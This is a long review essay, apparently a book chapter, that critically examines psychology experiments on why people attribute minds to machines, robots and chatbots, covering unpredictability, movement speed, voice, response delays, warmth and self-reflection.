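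The two descriptions also differ in that the owner chooses what the predictable Clocky will do, whereas the unpredictable Clocky seems to choose for itself. People could credit the unpredictable one with more free will for that reason alone, without feeling any need to predict it. A better comparison would include a clock that always runs away and that the owner can't reprogram, which would be predictable but outside the owner's control.

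An earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003) has the same difficulty. Participants who controlled an electromagnet that moved a set of marbles described the marbles as having intentions less often than participants without control, and they rarely did so at all. But the participants with control also knew why the marbles moved. Waytz and colleagues add that the experiment only counted anthropomorphic words, so the people without control may just have said more overall.

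In the study that most resembles using a chatbot, 55 visitors to the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago each sat at a computer and asked "Asimo", a robot shown on the screen, ten yes-or-no questions of their own. The answers did not depend on the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes in random order, others got eight yeses, and others got eight noes. Visitors who got the even mix rated Asimo's mind at 1.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.57 for mostly yes and 1.26 for mostly no.

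Waytz and colleagues attribute the difference to unpredictability, and the even mix scored significantly higher than the other two conditions combined. But it did not differ significantly from mostly yes alone, so much of the effect comes from how little mind people saw in a robot that kept saying no. A robot that answers no to eight questions out of ten looks stuck, while one that varies its answers could be considering each question. The visitors may therefore have responded to answers that seemed to depend on what they had asked, which is a different cue from surprise.

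### What the brain scans add

Ratings cannot show whether people mean it literally when they say a clock has a mind, so Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated nearly the same gadgets. If the ratings were only a figure of speech for unpredictable behaviour, the scans should not show people thinking about minds. Before the scan, participants had to learn which gadgets were unpredictable and pass a quiz without errors.

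Only one area was significantly more active for the unpredictable gadgets, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate, near the front of the brain. People use this area when they think about what others are thinking. Its activity correlated with activity in other regions that earlier research had linked to thinking about minds. The researchers found no difference in the regions they had linked in advance to living movement or to unpredictability itself.

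This is some evidence that people did more than notice that the gadgets were erratic. It is weaker evidence that they took the phrase literally, since people have to think about minds even to decide that it is only a joke. According to the paper, the same brain area also has other functions, including processing rewards and prediction errors. Every question in the scanner asked about a mind, so the scans can't show whether people would have thought about one unprompted.

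The ratings from the scanner make the problem with the wording look worse. Participants there answered only the question about "a mind of its own", and the unpredictable gadgets scored 2.73 on a five-point scale, against 1.58 for the others. That gap is more than three times as large as in the earlier gadget study, even though the scale was shorter. The earlier study had averaged the same question with others on traits such as consciousness and emotions. The scanner participants had also just passed a quiz on which gadgets were unpredictable, so they may have guessed what the experimenter hoped to find.

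### Is unpredictable behaviour itself evidence of a mind?

People might see more mind in an unpredictable machine simply because unpredictability is a sign of a mind. A cat, for example, is less predictable than a thermostat. In general, a surprising action should make someone more confident that a thing has a mind if things with minds are more likely to act that way than things without them. People could reason this way even if they had no wish to control the machine and didn't care what it did next.

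To check whether people make this association, Waytz and colleagues questioned another 39 people from the same university. Twenty-four said that predictable movement was more typical of humans than unpredictable movement. This result is inconclusive, since someone can think humans are fairly predictable and machines even more so. The researchers then asked which kind of movement in a device would remind them more of a human. Seventeen chose unpredictable, 15 chose predictable, and seven chose neither.

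The near-even split is weak evidence against the idea that unpredictability makes people think of humans. Only 32 people chose a side, so the true share choosing "unpredictable" could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The first question had also defined unpredictable movement as happening "in one of two ways at random", and people may have kept that definition in mind for the second, though random movement is not much like human behavior. A surprising action that clearly serves a purpose, such as a robot taking a different route to avoid a spill, is better evidence of a mind than a random one.

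A stronger test is to change how much people want to predict a machine without changing its behaviour. In the fifth study, 63 people watched six short videos of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before the robot finished its action. In one, a person hit the robot, and the screen then showed that the robot would either strike back or retract. Half the participants only read the two possible outcomes. The others had to predict which would happen and earned a dollar for each correct answer. Everyone rated the robot before seeing how the videos ended.

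The people who made paid predictions rated R1's mind at 2.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.65 in the other group. This is the best single result for the control account. Both groups had seen the same robot do the same things, so the difference cannot come from one group having better evidence of a mind.

The experiment has weaknesses, though. The participants who made predictions were also the ones who were paid, and someone who has to say whether a robot will hit back may start thinking about its intentions just because the task calls for it. The payment was meant to motivate people, but having everyone make predictions and paying only half of them would have isolated the effect of motivation. The paid group also gave somewhat higher ratings for traits such as efficiency, and the paper could not show that the increase was larger for mental traits. The sample was also small. An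 experiment of this size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about half the time.

Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior on perceptions*, tested a similar idea at Bielefeld University by telling some people that they would meet a robot. People who expected to meet an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than those who expected to meet a predictable one, and more than those who expected no meeting. The rival explanation does not easily explain the second comparison, because expecting to meet a robot gives people a reason to predict its behaviour but no information about whether it has a mind. However, expecting a meeting could also make people want social contact, so the need for control is not the only possible explanation.

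In a 2008 paper on what motivates anthropomorphism, Epley, Waytz and colleagues took another approach, comparing people who differ in how much they generally want control. They used dogs rather than machines. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their desire for control and watched a video of two dogs, one of which moved less predictably. They then rated each dog on traits such as having a conscious will. The less predictable dog got higher ratings, and people with a strong desire for control rated both dogs higher.

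The theory would more naturally predict that people with a strong desire for control rate the two dogs further apart, because the predictable dog already gives them what they want. If they rate both dogs higher, they may just tend to give high ratings. Two years later, Waytz and colleagues themselves called the study inconclusive. The dogs could have differed in some other way, such as attractiveness, and participants had not rated any non-mental traits, which would have shown whether the effect was specific to minds.

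### Losses and unfair treatment

People seem especially likely to look for intentions when something goes wrong. After a tiger attacked a performer in a Las Vegas show in 2003, many people said the tiger had gone crazy. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* cites the comedian Chris Rock's reply that the tiger had acted like a tiger.

In 2009, Carey Morewedge had people play games in which they exchanged money with an unknown partner. Participants who lost money or received an unfair share were more likely to think they had been playing with an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. Waytz's chapter attributes this to a need for explanation that is greater after bad outcomes than after good ones.

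The result also fits the rival account. A person playing for money has a reason to keep more of it, whereas a simple program might well divide it evenly or at random. An unfair offer is therefore reasonable evidence of a person, even if the participant has little desire to explain it. Participants also had to judge whether their partner was a person or a program, not whether a known program had intentions. Someone whose chatbot has deleted their files already knows it is a program and can only ask what kind of program would do that.

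Both accounts predict that cheating by a machine is an even stronger cue, because it is unexpected, puts the person at a disadvantage and serves a purpose. Cheating is therefore a poor test of which account is right. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need to compare a program that cheats in its own favour with one that makes equally surprising mistakes in the player's favour. If surprise alone were enough, people should see equal intention in both programs.

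### Does seeing a mind help people understand?

According to the control account, attributing a mind also gives people a sense that they know what is going on. In their last study, Waytz and colleagues showed 42 people videos of a puppy, Clocky, a set of moving shapes, and Kismet, the sociable robot that was also one of Gray and colleagues' characters. Each participant wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. They then rated how well they understood and could predict each one.

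Participants felt they understood and could predict the humanised ones better. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. Part of this effect may come from the writing task. Few people have described a puppy without mentioning anything it wants, and struggling to write that paragraph could make them feel they don't understand the puppy. In the museum study, visitors who got the even mix of answers saw more mind in Asimo but did not report understanding it any better than the others did.

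No one checked whether the participants' predictions were right, either, so *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* leaves open whether anthropomorphising a chess computer helps a player beat it or only makes the player feel more in control. The difference matters because users may act on that feeling. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot gave a wrong answer because it was tired may feel they understand the error, wait until morning to ask again, and get the same wrong answer.

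### Which results have held up

The link between unpredictability or lack of control and higher ratings of mind has the most support. Waytz and colleagues found it again in the scanner with nearly the same gadgets, and Eyssel and colleagues found a version of it in another laboratory. Xiao and colleagues found a link between controllability and lower ratings in a far larger sample, which is consistent with this but is only a correlation.

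The evidence that a motive produces the link is weaker. The paid-prediction and essay experiments each seem to rest on a single sample, of 63 and 42 people respectively. The paid-prediction experiment, like the gadget and museum studies, also combined intentions, consciousness and emotions in one score, so it can't show whether the wish to predict raises perceived agency in particular.

It is also uncertain how far results about alarm clocks apply to language models. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* studies the wish for control in conversations with AI assistants, but its users are simulated, so it can't show how the wish affects real users. Chatbots are also unpredictable in a different way from the gadgets. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but its answers will usually be relevant, whereas Asimo's varied answers had nothing to do with the question. An experimenter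 could make a chatbot always give the same answer to the same question for half the participants, and pay half of each group to predict when it will refuse a request. If unpredictability is simply evidence of a mind, the payment should not change how much of a mind participants attribute to the chatbot.

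## Experiments on faces, voices, movement and timing

Loneliness and the wish for control are states of the person, but the theory's third factor, elicited agent knowledge, also depends on how much the machine resembles a human. Experimenters have tested this by changing how a thing moves, looks, sounds or times its replies while keeping everything else as similar as they can. Most of the effects are small, and in one robot experiment the effect was the opposite of the theory's prediction.

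### Movement at human speed

Movement can make people see a mind in something with no other human feature. The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film are the classic example. They moved at a human pace and performed recognisable actions, so either could explain why viewers saw a human drama.

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) tested pace separately. Sixty-three undergraduates watched nine films of robots, action figures and an animation. Each film had a slow, a medium and a fast version, with the medium one roughly matching the rhythm of an adult walking. Participants rated how conscious and intelligent each thing seemed, how intentional its behaviour was and how much it thought about what it was doing. Ratings were highest at the medium speed and lowest at the fast one. But the fast films lasted three seconds on average and the slow ones almost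 a minute and a half, so people had very different amounts of time to form an impression.

Another of their experiments avoided this problem. 94 undergraduates watched an animated purple blob ooze down a city street and eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, while the people in the background moved at the same pace as the blob, a third of its pace or more than three times its pace. Participants saw the most mind in the blob when it kept pace with the people. This suggests that perceived mind depends on how fast something moves compared with the humans around it. However, the difference was right at the threshold of statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

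Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, offer a different explanation of the speed effect. They showed people videos of pedestrians and found that those walking at an average speed received more positive and fewer negative judgements. If people simply prefer things that move normally, they may call them intelligent because of that preference. This is a good objection to the 2007 paper's findings about human walkers. It is less convincing for the blob, because saying that it ate a car intentionally expresses little approval.

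The speed findings apply most directly to robots and animated avatars. A humanoid robot that takes a minute to pick up a cup may seem to have less of a mind than one that does it at human speed, even if the same software controls both.

### Bodies and faces

Humanoid robots usually differ from other robots in how they move and talk as well as how they look. *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, by Crowell, Deska and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment that separated appearance from behaviour. In it, 99 students watched a video of someone chatting with a robot about its abilities and about college football. Some saw Nao, which has a humanoid body, and the others saw PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with cameras, speakers and grippers. Both robots followed the same script in the same voice and made comparable movements. Before the video, the researchers told half the students that the robot acted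 on its own and the other half that a person in another room controlled it.

In an experiment by Crowell and colleagues, students attributed more humanlike traits to PeopleBot than to the humanoid robot Nao. On a separate checklist, they attributed more humanlike social qualities to the remote-controlled robot than to the autonomous one. The researchers had expected the humanoid and the autonomous robot to seem more human.

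Nao is less than two feet tall, and Crowell and colleagues suggest it may have looked like a toy. The way they measured humanlike traits may also have lowered its score. Students ranked 14 adjectives by how well they fitted the robot, using the same list as the experiment on loneliness and pets. Seven adjectives, such as "thoughtful", counted as humanlike and seven, such as "agile" and "energetic", as behavioural. Because this was a ranking, placing the behavioural traits higher pushed the humanlike ones down. A small robot with legs probably looks more agile than a tall one without them, so Nao could have scored lower even if students saw just as much mind in it.

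The reversed results could also be due to chance. The researchers analysed appearance, autonomy and the student's gender together, which gives seven effects to test on each measure. Even if none were real, each measure would have about a 30% chance of showing at least one significant result. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a human shape makes people see less mind, but it counts against the idea that a human shape reliably makes people see much more mind when the behaviour stays the same.

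Faces may affect people differently from whole bodies. In the experiments that blended dolls' faces with human ones, people judged a face alive once it had enough human features. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) cites one experiment in which people trusted a computer more when it had a more humanlike face, and another in which they trusted a robot more when its eyes stayed one colour instead of changing to show its status. Neither finding shows that people saw more of a mind, and eyes that turn green when a robot speaks may just be distracting.

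### Voice

The psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley tested whether people infer a mind more readily from speech than from text, reasoning that a voice adds cues such as tone and pace to the words. In four experiments, people were more likely to mistake a computer-generated script for a human's when they heard it spoken, and more likely to mistake a person's words for a machine's when they only read them.

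Participants in these experiments judged whether the words came from a person or a machine. Someone using a voice assistant already knows it is a machine, but may still find it more humanlike with a voice. The experiments therefore show that a voice makes people more likely to think the words came from a person, but not whether it makes a known machine seem to have more of a mind.

Cohn and colleagues came closer to that question in a study of 2,165 American adults. Participants were told they were using a question-answering system, but the answers had been prepared in advance and made to look like a language model's output. Each participant clicked a button to ask 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, such as whether cancer is hereditary. Half only read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

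After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was and scored the system on five scales: fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to real, and incompetent to competent. Cohn and colleagues added these five scores to measure anthropomorphism.

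People who heard the voice gave anthropomorphism scores about 0.7 points higher on a measure with a maximum of 25, a difference of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. With more than 2,000 participants, even an effect this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but most people who hear a voice like this will not see the system very differently.

The separate scales help show what the voice changed. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, analysed them for 1,485 of the original participants, chosen to make four generational groups of similar size. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report 1,530 participants in what appears to be an earlier version of the same analysis, with the same main results.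 Neither paper reports a new experiment, so their agreement with the 2024 paper is not a replication.

In this smaller group, the voice raised ratings of how human-like and competent the system seemed. It had no detectable effect on ratings of whether the system was conscious, the scale closest to mind attribution. The two increases were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for education, gender, race and ethnicity, although they stayed in the same direction. So the best available experiment on voice shows that it makes a system seem slightly more human-like, but not that it makes people think the system has experiences.

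People who heard the voice also rated the answers as more accurate, even though the answers were identical. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check the answer. Participants with higher anthropomorphism scores did trust the system more, though one of the five anthropomorphism scales also measures competence, which overlaps with trust. The experiment provides little evidence that making a system more humanlike increases trust, since the voice raised anthropomorphism scores without a detectable increase in overall trust. However, the voice raised those scores so little that any resulting increase in trust would have been small.

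Participants in this set-up never spoke, could not ask a follow-up question and heard only one synthetic voice. A voice assistant built on a language model can now hold a conversation and respond to what someone has just told it, which may make the voice more convincing. But conversation also changes the content, which may matter more than the sound. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that, across more than 2,000 interactions with language models, warmth and cognitive empathy predicted how humanlike people thought a model was.

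### "I" or "the system"

Cohn and colleagues also varied how the system referred to itself. Half the participants saw answers that began "Here's what I found", and the rest saw "Here's what the system found". The wording made no difference to anthropomorphism, with or without the voice.

A chatbot's use of "I" may still be harmful despite this result. As Cohn and colleagues point out, participants saw the same opening 20 times and may have stopped noticing it. "I found" is also one of the least personal things a chatbot can write about itself, since search engines find things too. "I was worried about you" attributes a feeling to the system, and would sound much stranger with "the system" in place of "I". A fairer test would use "I" throughout a conversation.

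The wording did affect some judgements about individual topics. When the system used "I", people rated its medication answers as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but its career answers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system seem like an expert on medicines but made its career answers seem more like opinions. That is plausible, but they had not predicted this pattern, and with five topics and several ratings, there were many opportunities for a difference to appear by chance.

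An earlier experiment that Cohn and colleagues describe did find an effect when it combined "I" with another cue. Young adults talked to a customer-service agent that either replied at once without referring to itself, or replied after a delay and used words such as "I" and "me". They found the second version more humanlike and trusted it more. The experiment changed both cues together, so its results can't show whether the delay caused the whole effect or "I" also matters, perhaps only in a real exchange.

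### Lower ratings by the youngest adults

In the 2026 analysis, the gap in anthropomorphism scores between participants aged 18 to 26 and those aged 58 to 77 was about three times the gap between people who heard the voice and people who didn't. The younger group scored 1.1 points below the average of the four generations, while the older group scored about half a point above it.

Generation Z, the youngest group, also rated the system as less trustworthy and its answers as less accurate. After adjustment for other demographic differences, the group's ratings remained lower on only one of the five anthropomorphism scales, consciousness. So age seems related to mind attribution in particular, whereas the voice mainly affected how human and competent the system seemed.

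Younger adults may have given lower ratings because they had used more AI systems and heard more about their mistakes. The theory predicts that people with more relevant knowledge will rely less on what they know about humans. But the researchers did not measure how much each person had used AI or understood it. Young adults could have given lower ratings because they understand language models, because they grew up with voice assistants that often misunderstood them, or because they are warier of information from any source. Since everyone took part at about the same time, the study also cannot show whether people in this generation will see more mind in AI systems as they get older.

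Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities*, found a similar age pattern in a very different setting. In posts from three Reddit communities about AI companions, adults anthropomorphised chatbots more than teenagers did, and women did so more than men. People who post in these communities are not typical users, and many of the adults may have belonged to Generation Z. But the age difference is further evidence against the common assumption that the youngest users are the most likely to anthropomorphise chatbots.

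Heyselaar's idea that social responses to a technology fade as people get used to it would also explain why young people gave lower ratings. However, it would suggest that the voice should affect young people less, and Cohn and colleagues found that the voice raised anthropomorphism by a similar amount in every generation. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the overall effect of the voice was so small that the study could easily have missed a difference between generations.

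The link between anthropomorphism and trust was less clear among the oldest participants. Baby Boomers gave higher anthropomorphism scores than average but lower ratings for the accuracy of the answers. Older people were also more likely to want to check answers about health and medication, and less likely to check answers about cooking or travel.

### Response delays and typing indicators

In conversation between people, a pause can mean that someone is thinking. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users interpret a chatbot's delays the same way. In the experiment, 240 people used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest appeared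 at the same rate for everyone.

People who waited only two seconds for a reply rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited nine or twenty seconds did. Many participants attributed the delay to the AI deliberating, but some became frustrated or doubted the system when the wait was long. The length of the delay did not noticeably change people's behavior, such as how many prompts they wrote.

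People can rate a reply as thoughtful without attributing thought to the system, just as they can call a birthday present thoughtful without supposing that the present thinks. The participants' comments about deliberation are better evidence, but they may not be literal either, since people also say that a slow laptop is "thinking".

Even if they meant it, the belief may be fairly sensible. AI companies offer faster and slower modes, and the slower ones do more work before answering. A user who has learned this has good reason to expect a better answer after a longer wait, without comparing the chatbot to a person. In Tan's experiment, the model did no extra work during the added seconds, but participants could not have known that. The delay effect could therefore come from what people know about AI, what they know about each other, or both.

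Researchers could test why people rate delayed replies as more thoughtful by telling half the participants that the delay comes from a slow internet connection. If the ratings rise because people think the system is working harder, the effect should disappear in that group, but it should remain if people are responding automatically to the pause.

Delays seem to have a worse effect in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked with animated characters that ran on language models. Longer delays reduced trust and made people less willing to keep talking. Most said they would use a system with the fastest responses, and they rejected the slowest. A silence of several seconds is awkward in face-to-face conversation, but people expect to wait for help with an email.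 So the same delay could make a text chatbot seem thoughtful and an avatar seem broken. However, the two experiments measured different things, and neither directly measured how much of a mind people saw in the system.

Many chat programs show three moving dots while preparing a reply, as messaging apps do when a friend is typing. The dots could suggest that someone is at the other end, or just reassure people that the program hasn't crashed. Cohn and colleagues couldn't measure the dots' effect in their experiment because every participant saw them for a second and a half before each answer. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Tan and colleagues, in which showing the message "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made a system seem more transparent and increased trust in it. But unlike the dots, that message also tells people what the system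 is supposedly doing. A proper test would compare the dots with a plain progress bar during the same wait.

The speed at which the text appears may also matter. Tan and colleagues set it at 25 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or roughly a thousand words a minute, which is far faster than anyone types. If the preference for human speed applies to text as well as to moving bodies, a chatbot that wrote at typing speed would seem to have more of a mind. It may not apply to text, because readers may not think of text appearing on a screen as something the chatbot is doing.

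### Automatic responses or beliefs about the system?

A cue could affect people automatically, as Nass and Moon argued social cues do, or by changing what they believe about the system. An automatic response should stay much the same whatever people know about the system, but a response that depends on a belief should change when the belief does.

The voice results fit an automatic response fairly well, since the voice raised ratings by a similar amount in every generation, even though the generations differed in their overall views of the system. But people were aware of the cue. Cohn and colleagues asked participants whether the system was like a real person, and analysed 400 of their answers. Those who had heard the voice mentioned its style of conversation as a reason more often. They may have used the voice as evidence when they rated the system, or they may have looked for a reason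 only when asked for one.

Macrine (2026) points out in *The Embodied Hijack* that people keep describing AI systems as knowing, wanting and understanding even when they know the systems have no inner life. We would expect this if cues automatically led people to attribute minds to the systems, but it could also be just a habit of speech.

The robot experiment is the only one here that changed people's beliefs directly. All the students saw the same video, but those who thought a person was controlling the robot attributed more humanlike social qualities to it. Crowell and colleagues think these students were describing the operator, not the robot, in which case the belief did not make the robot itself seem more minded. A similar confusion could arise with a chatbot if customers think a member of staff might be supervising it.

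Automatic responses and beliefs could also both contribute. The blob seemed more minded when the people around it moved at its speed, and it is hard to think of a considered belief that would produce this effect. The preference for slower replies, by contrast, could come from a belief that a slower system has done more work. To separate the two for voice, an experimenter could first have half the participants hear the system's synthetic voice reading train announcements. This would give them reason to think the voice is an add-on that shows nothing about the system. If the voice still made the system seem more humanlike to them, that would be good evidence of an automatic response.

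## Experiments on how a chatbot converses

In many of the experiments so far, the machine's responses did not depend on what the person said. A chatbot built on a language model replies to what someone has just written, so how it converses can also be a cue. Researchers can change how it converses without changing the model by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts.

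### What people notice

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, 1,100 participants in ten countries each talked to the chatbot in their own language for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Participants then rated it on ten attributes and described in their own words what had made it seem human or not.

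Participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1% of answers). They also often mentioned how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24.4%), response speed (22.5%) and authenticity (18.4%). Far fewer mentioned intelligence (8.8%) or empathy (5.5%), and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality, warmth or a soul.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphise a chatbot because of how it writes and builds rapport, and that the illusion of a sentient machine has little to do with it. Few participants mentioned consciousness unprompted, yet when the same participants had to rate the chatbot, 75% put it on the conscious side of the scale. The researchers suspect that the question itself suggested the idea. That may be part of the explanation, but a simpler reason for the few unprompted mentions is that nobody can see consciousness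 in a chat. Someone asked why a pen pal seems human would mention her jokes and quick replies rather than her consciousness, although they certainly believe she is conscious. Participants might likewise have inferred consciousness from the flow of the conversation, so the fact that few mentioned it does not show that they made no such inference.

The percentages also combine positive and negative mentions. Someone who thought the replies came too fast for a human counts towards the 22.5%, and so does someone who liked the pace. The figure is evidence that people notice speed, but not of whether fast replies make a chatbot seem more or less human.

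The labelling of answers was also rough. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted them using 38 labels. When two researchers independently labelled 100 participants' answers, their average agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This problem is too small to explain the gap between conversation flow and consciousness, but the order of the most popular features could easily be wrong.

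People may also be mistaken about what influenced them. Almost nobody mentioned warmth, although it clearly affected how human a chatbot seemed in experiments that varied it. Everyone in this study talked to the same fairly friendly model, so they had no colder version to compare it with.

Overall, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues formed these two groups after seeing the scores, which makes the gap look bigger than it would if they had chosen the groups in advance. People in some countries may also be more willing to use the top of any rating scale. Prior AI use had no detectable effect on ratings. Ratings rose with age and then fell, with a peak around the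 late forties when calculated from the published coefficients. Cohn and colleagues found that older Americans anthropomorphised more, but that pattern may not hold everywhere.

### Making the same model more humanlike

The second experiment tested whether the chatbot's manner affects how people see it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the chatbot.

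The four versions of the chatbot combined two designs with two levels of sociability. The humanlike chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like one had a robot emoji and answered quickly, evenly and neutrally. In either design, a sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while an unsociable one stuck to facts and the task.

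People who talked to the most humanlike version rated it 0.386 points more humanlike on the five-point scale than people who talked to the plainest one. That is about a third of a standard deviation, twice the effect of the voice in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. The humanlike design raised the rating by 0.204 on its own, and sociability raised it by 0.181. These add up almost exactly to the combined effect, so neither effect seems to depend on the other.

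In *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, which describes an earlier experiment, Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl report that nonverbal cues such as emojis and pauses made a text chatbot seem less human when used alone, but more human when the chatbot also had humanlike wording or a human identity. Schimmelpfennig's positive effect is compatible with this finding, because the humanlike design combined emojis and pauses with a name and a human picture. Since these cues were tested together, the newer experiment can't show which of them mattered.

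Seven of the ten ratings rose significantly. The three that did not were perceived intelligence, competence and consciousness, so the seven include feelings, empathy and having a soul. People rated the friendlier chatbot as having more feelings but not as significantly more conscious, which is odd if being conscious means being able to feel.

The consciousness rating may have moved less than the "feelings" rating because, as Gray and colleagues found, people associate consciousness with experience and agency about equally. A warm manner could make a chatbot seem more capable of feeling without making it seem more intelligent. It is less convincing that the consciousness rating had no room to rise. Three quarters of people in the first experiment already thought the chatbot was conscious, but even more (78%) had rated it as empathetic, and the empathy rating still went up. The researchers'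 instructions may also have mattered, since a chatbot that cannot claim emotions gives people little direct reason to call it conscious, even if it uses cheerful emojis.

The paper's abstract states that the humanlike version increased anthropomorphism in all the sampled countries, but the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan. The true effect could still be the same in all six countries. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and a sample of that size would detect such an effect about six times in ten, so we should expect roughly three or four significant results out of six.

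### Warmth, competence and empathy

Schimmelpfennig's sociable chatbot was both warm and empathetic. Kadambi and colleagues separated these traits in an experiment with 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, using Google's Gemini 2.0. The chatbots varied in warmth and competence for 58 participants, and in cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else feels, as in "it sounds as if the waiting was worse than the result", while affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as in "that makes me sad too".

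Each trait had a minimal, medium and maximal level, which gives nine combinations per group. Every participant had two short interactions with each combination, on an assigned topic such as biology or relationship advice, and then rated that combination on seven-point scales.

Warmth had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, with the friendliest version rated 1.31 points higher than the least friendly. Affective empathy raised the rating by 0.49 points and cognitive empathy by 0.37. Competence made no significant difference to the rating, even though it raised participants' trust by more than two points, which shows they noticed it.

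Competence doesn't make a chatbot seem human, probably because people expect computers to be good at biology questions. A wrong or muddled answer could also come from either a person or a broken machine, and a perfect one from an expert or an encyclopaedia. People seem to judge competence separately from humanlikeness, which is a problem for anthropomorphism scores that include it, as Cohn and colleagues' did.

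Most of the effect of warmth came from the step from minimal to medium, which added 1.02 points. The further step to maximal added only 0.29, which was not statistically significant. Increasing either kind of empathy above the medium level also had no further effect. The experiment is better evidence that a cold chatbot seems like a machine than that a very warm one seems like a person. A company whose chatbot is already pleasant might therefore change little by making it much warmer.

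The size of the warmth effect also depends on the method. Kadambi's participants each encountered all nine versions in turn, so they could easily notice that some were friendly and others curt. Schimmelpfennig's participants each encountered only one version and had nothing to compare it with, and the effect of sociability was 0.181 on a five-point scale. Real users are usually in the same position as Schimmelpfennig's participants, but someone who switches between two chatbots, or whose chatbot changes overnight after an update, is closer to Kadambi's.

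Longer conversations give similar results. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) had 163 people in Italy chat with a language model for eight minutes about anything they liked. Some talked to a "relational" version that was warm and empathetic, some to a factual version that avoided emotional language, and some to the default version. People found the relational version more human and more empathetic than the other two, and felt closer to it.

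This experiment also measured attributed experience more directly. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that people who talked to the relational chatbot believed it had a greater capacity for emotions and reported a stronger sense of belonging after the chat. The default version scored about the same as the factual one, so adding warmth to an ordinary chatbot did make a difference here. That seems to conflict with the levelling-off in Kadambi's results, but a model's default setting need not correspond to "medium" warmth. Alessia Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have since become more relational by default, in which case the same comparison might now show a smaller gap.

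A second study, with 158 participants, tested whether the topic matters as much as the manner. The chatbot asked some participants small-talk questions and others personal questions adapted from an exercise psychologists use to make strangers feel close. Telari and colleagues again found that the relational style increased closeness. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. People who were asked them revealed more about themselves, those who revealed more felt that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and those who felt this also felt closer to it.

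Only the start of that chain is experimental, because the researchers assigned the questions and the style but not how understood people felt. Someone who has taken a liking to a chatbot after two minutes may both tell it more and rate its understanding generously, which would produce the same correlations. People can also feel close to a chatbot without believing that it feels anything, just as they can be attached to a diary.

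### A chatbot that talks about itself

A relational chatbot might express warmth by acknowledging the user's feelings ("that must have been hard for you") or by claiming feelings of its own ("I felt sad reading that"). The experiments on warmth mostly combine the two. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*.

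Researchers scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, for eight features, including empathy towards the user, emotions the AI expressed as its own, knowledge, fluency, and "metacognitive self-reflection", meaning that the AI treats itself as a distinct entity and reflects on its internal states. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one. The researchers first explained what they meant by subjective consciousness, so the term was probably less ambiguous here than in Schimmelpfennig's survey.

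Kang and colleagues ran a regression for each person to find which features predicted that person's ratings. Self-reflection, such as the AI wondering about its own nature, significantly raised perceived consciousness for 39 people, and the AI's own emotions did so for 35. Knowledge, such as reciting facts, lowered it for 39. Empathy towards the user was neutral.

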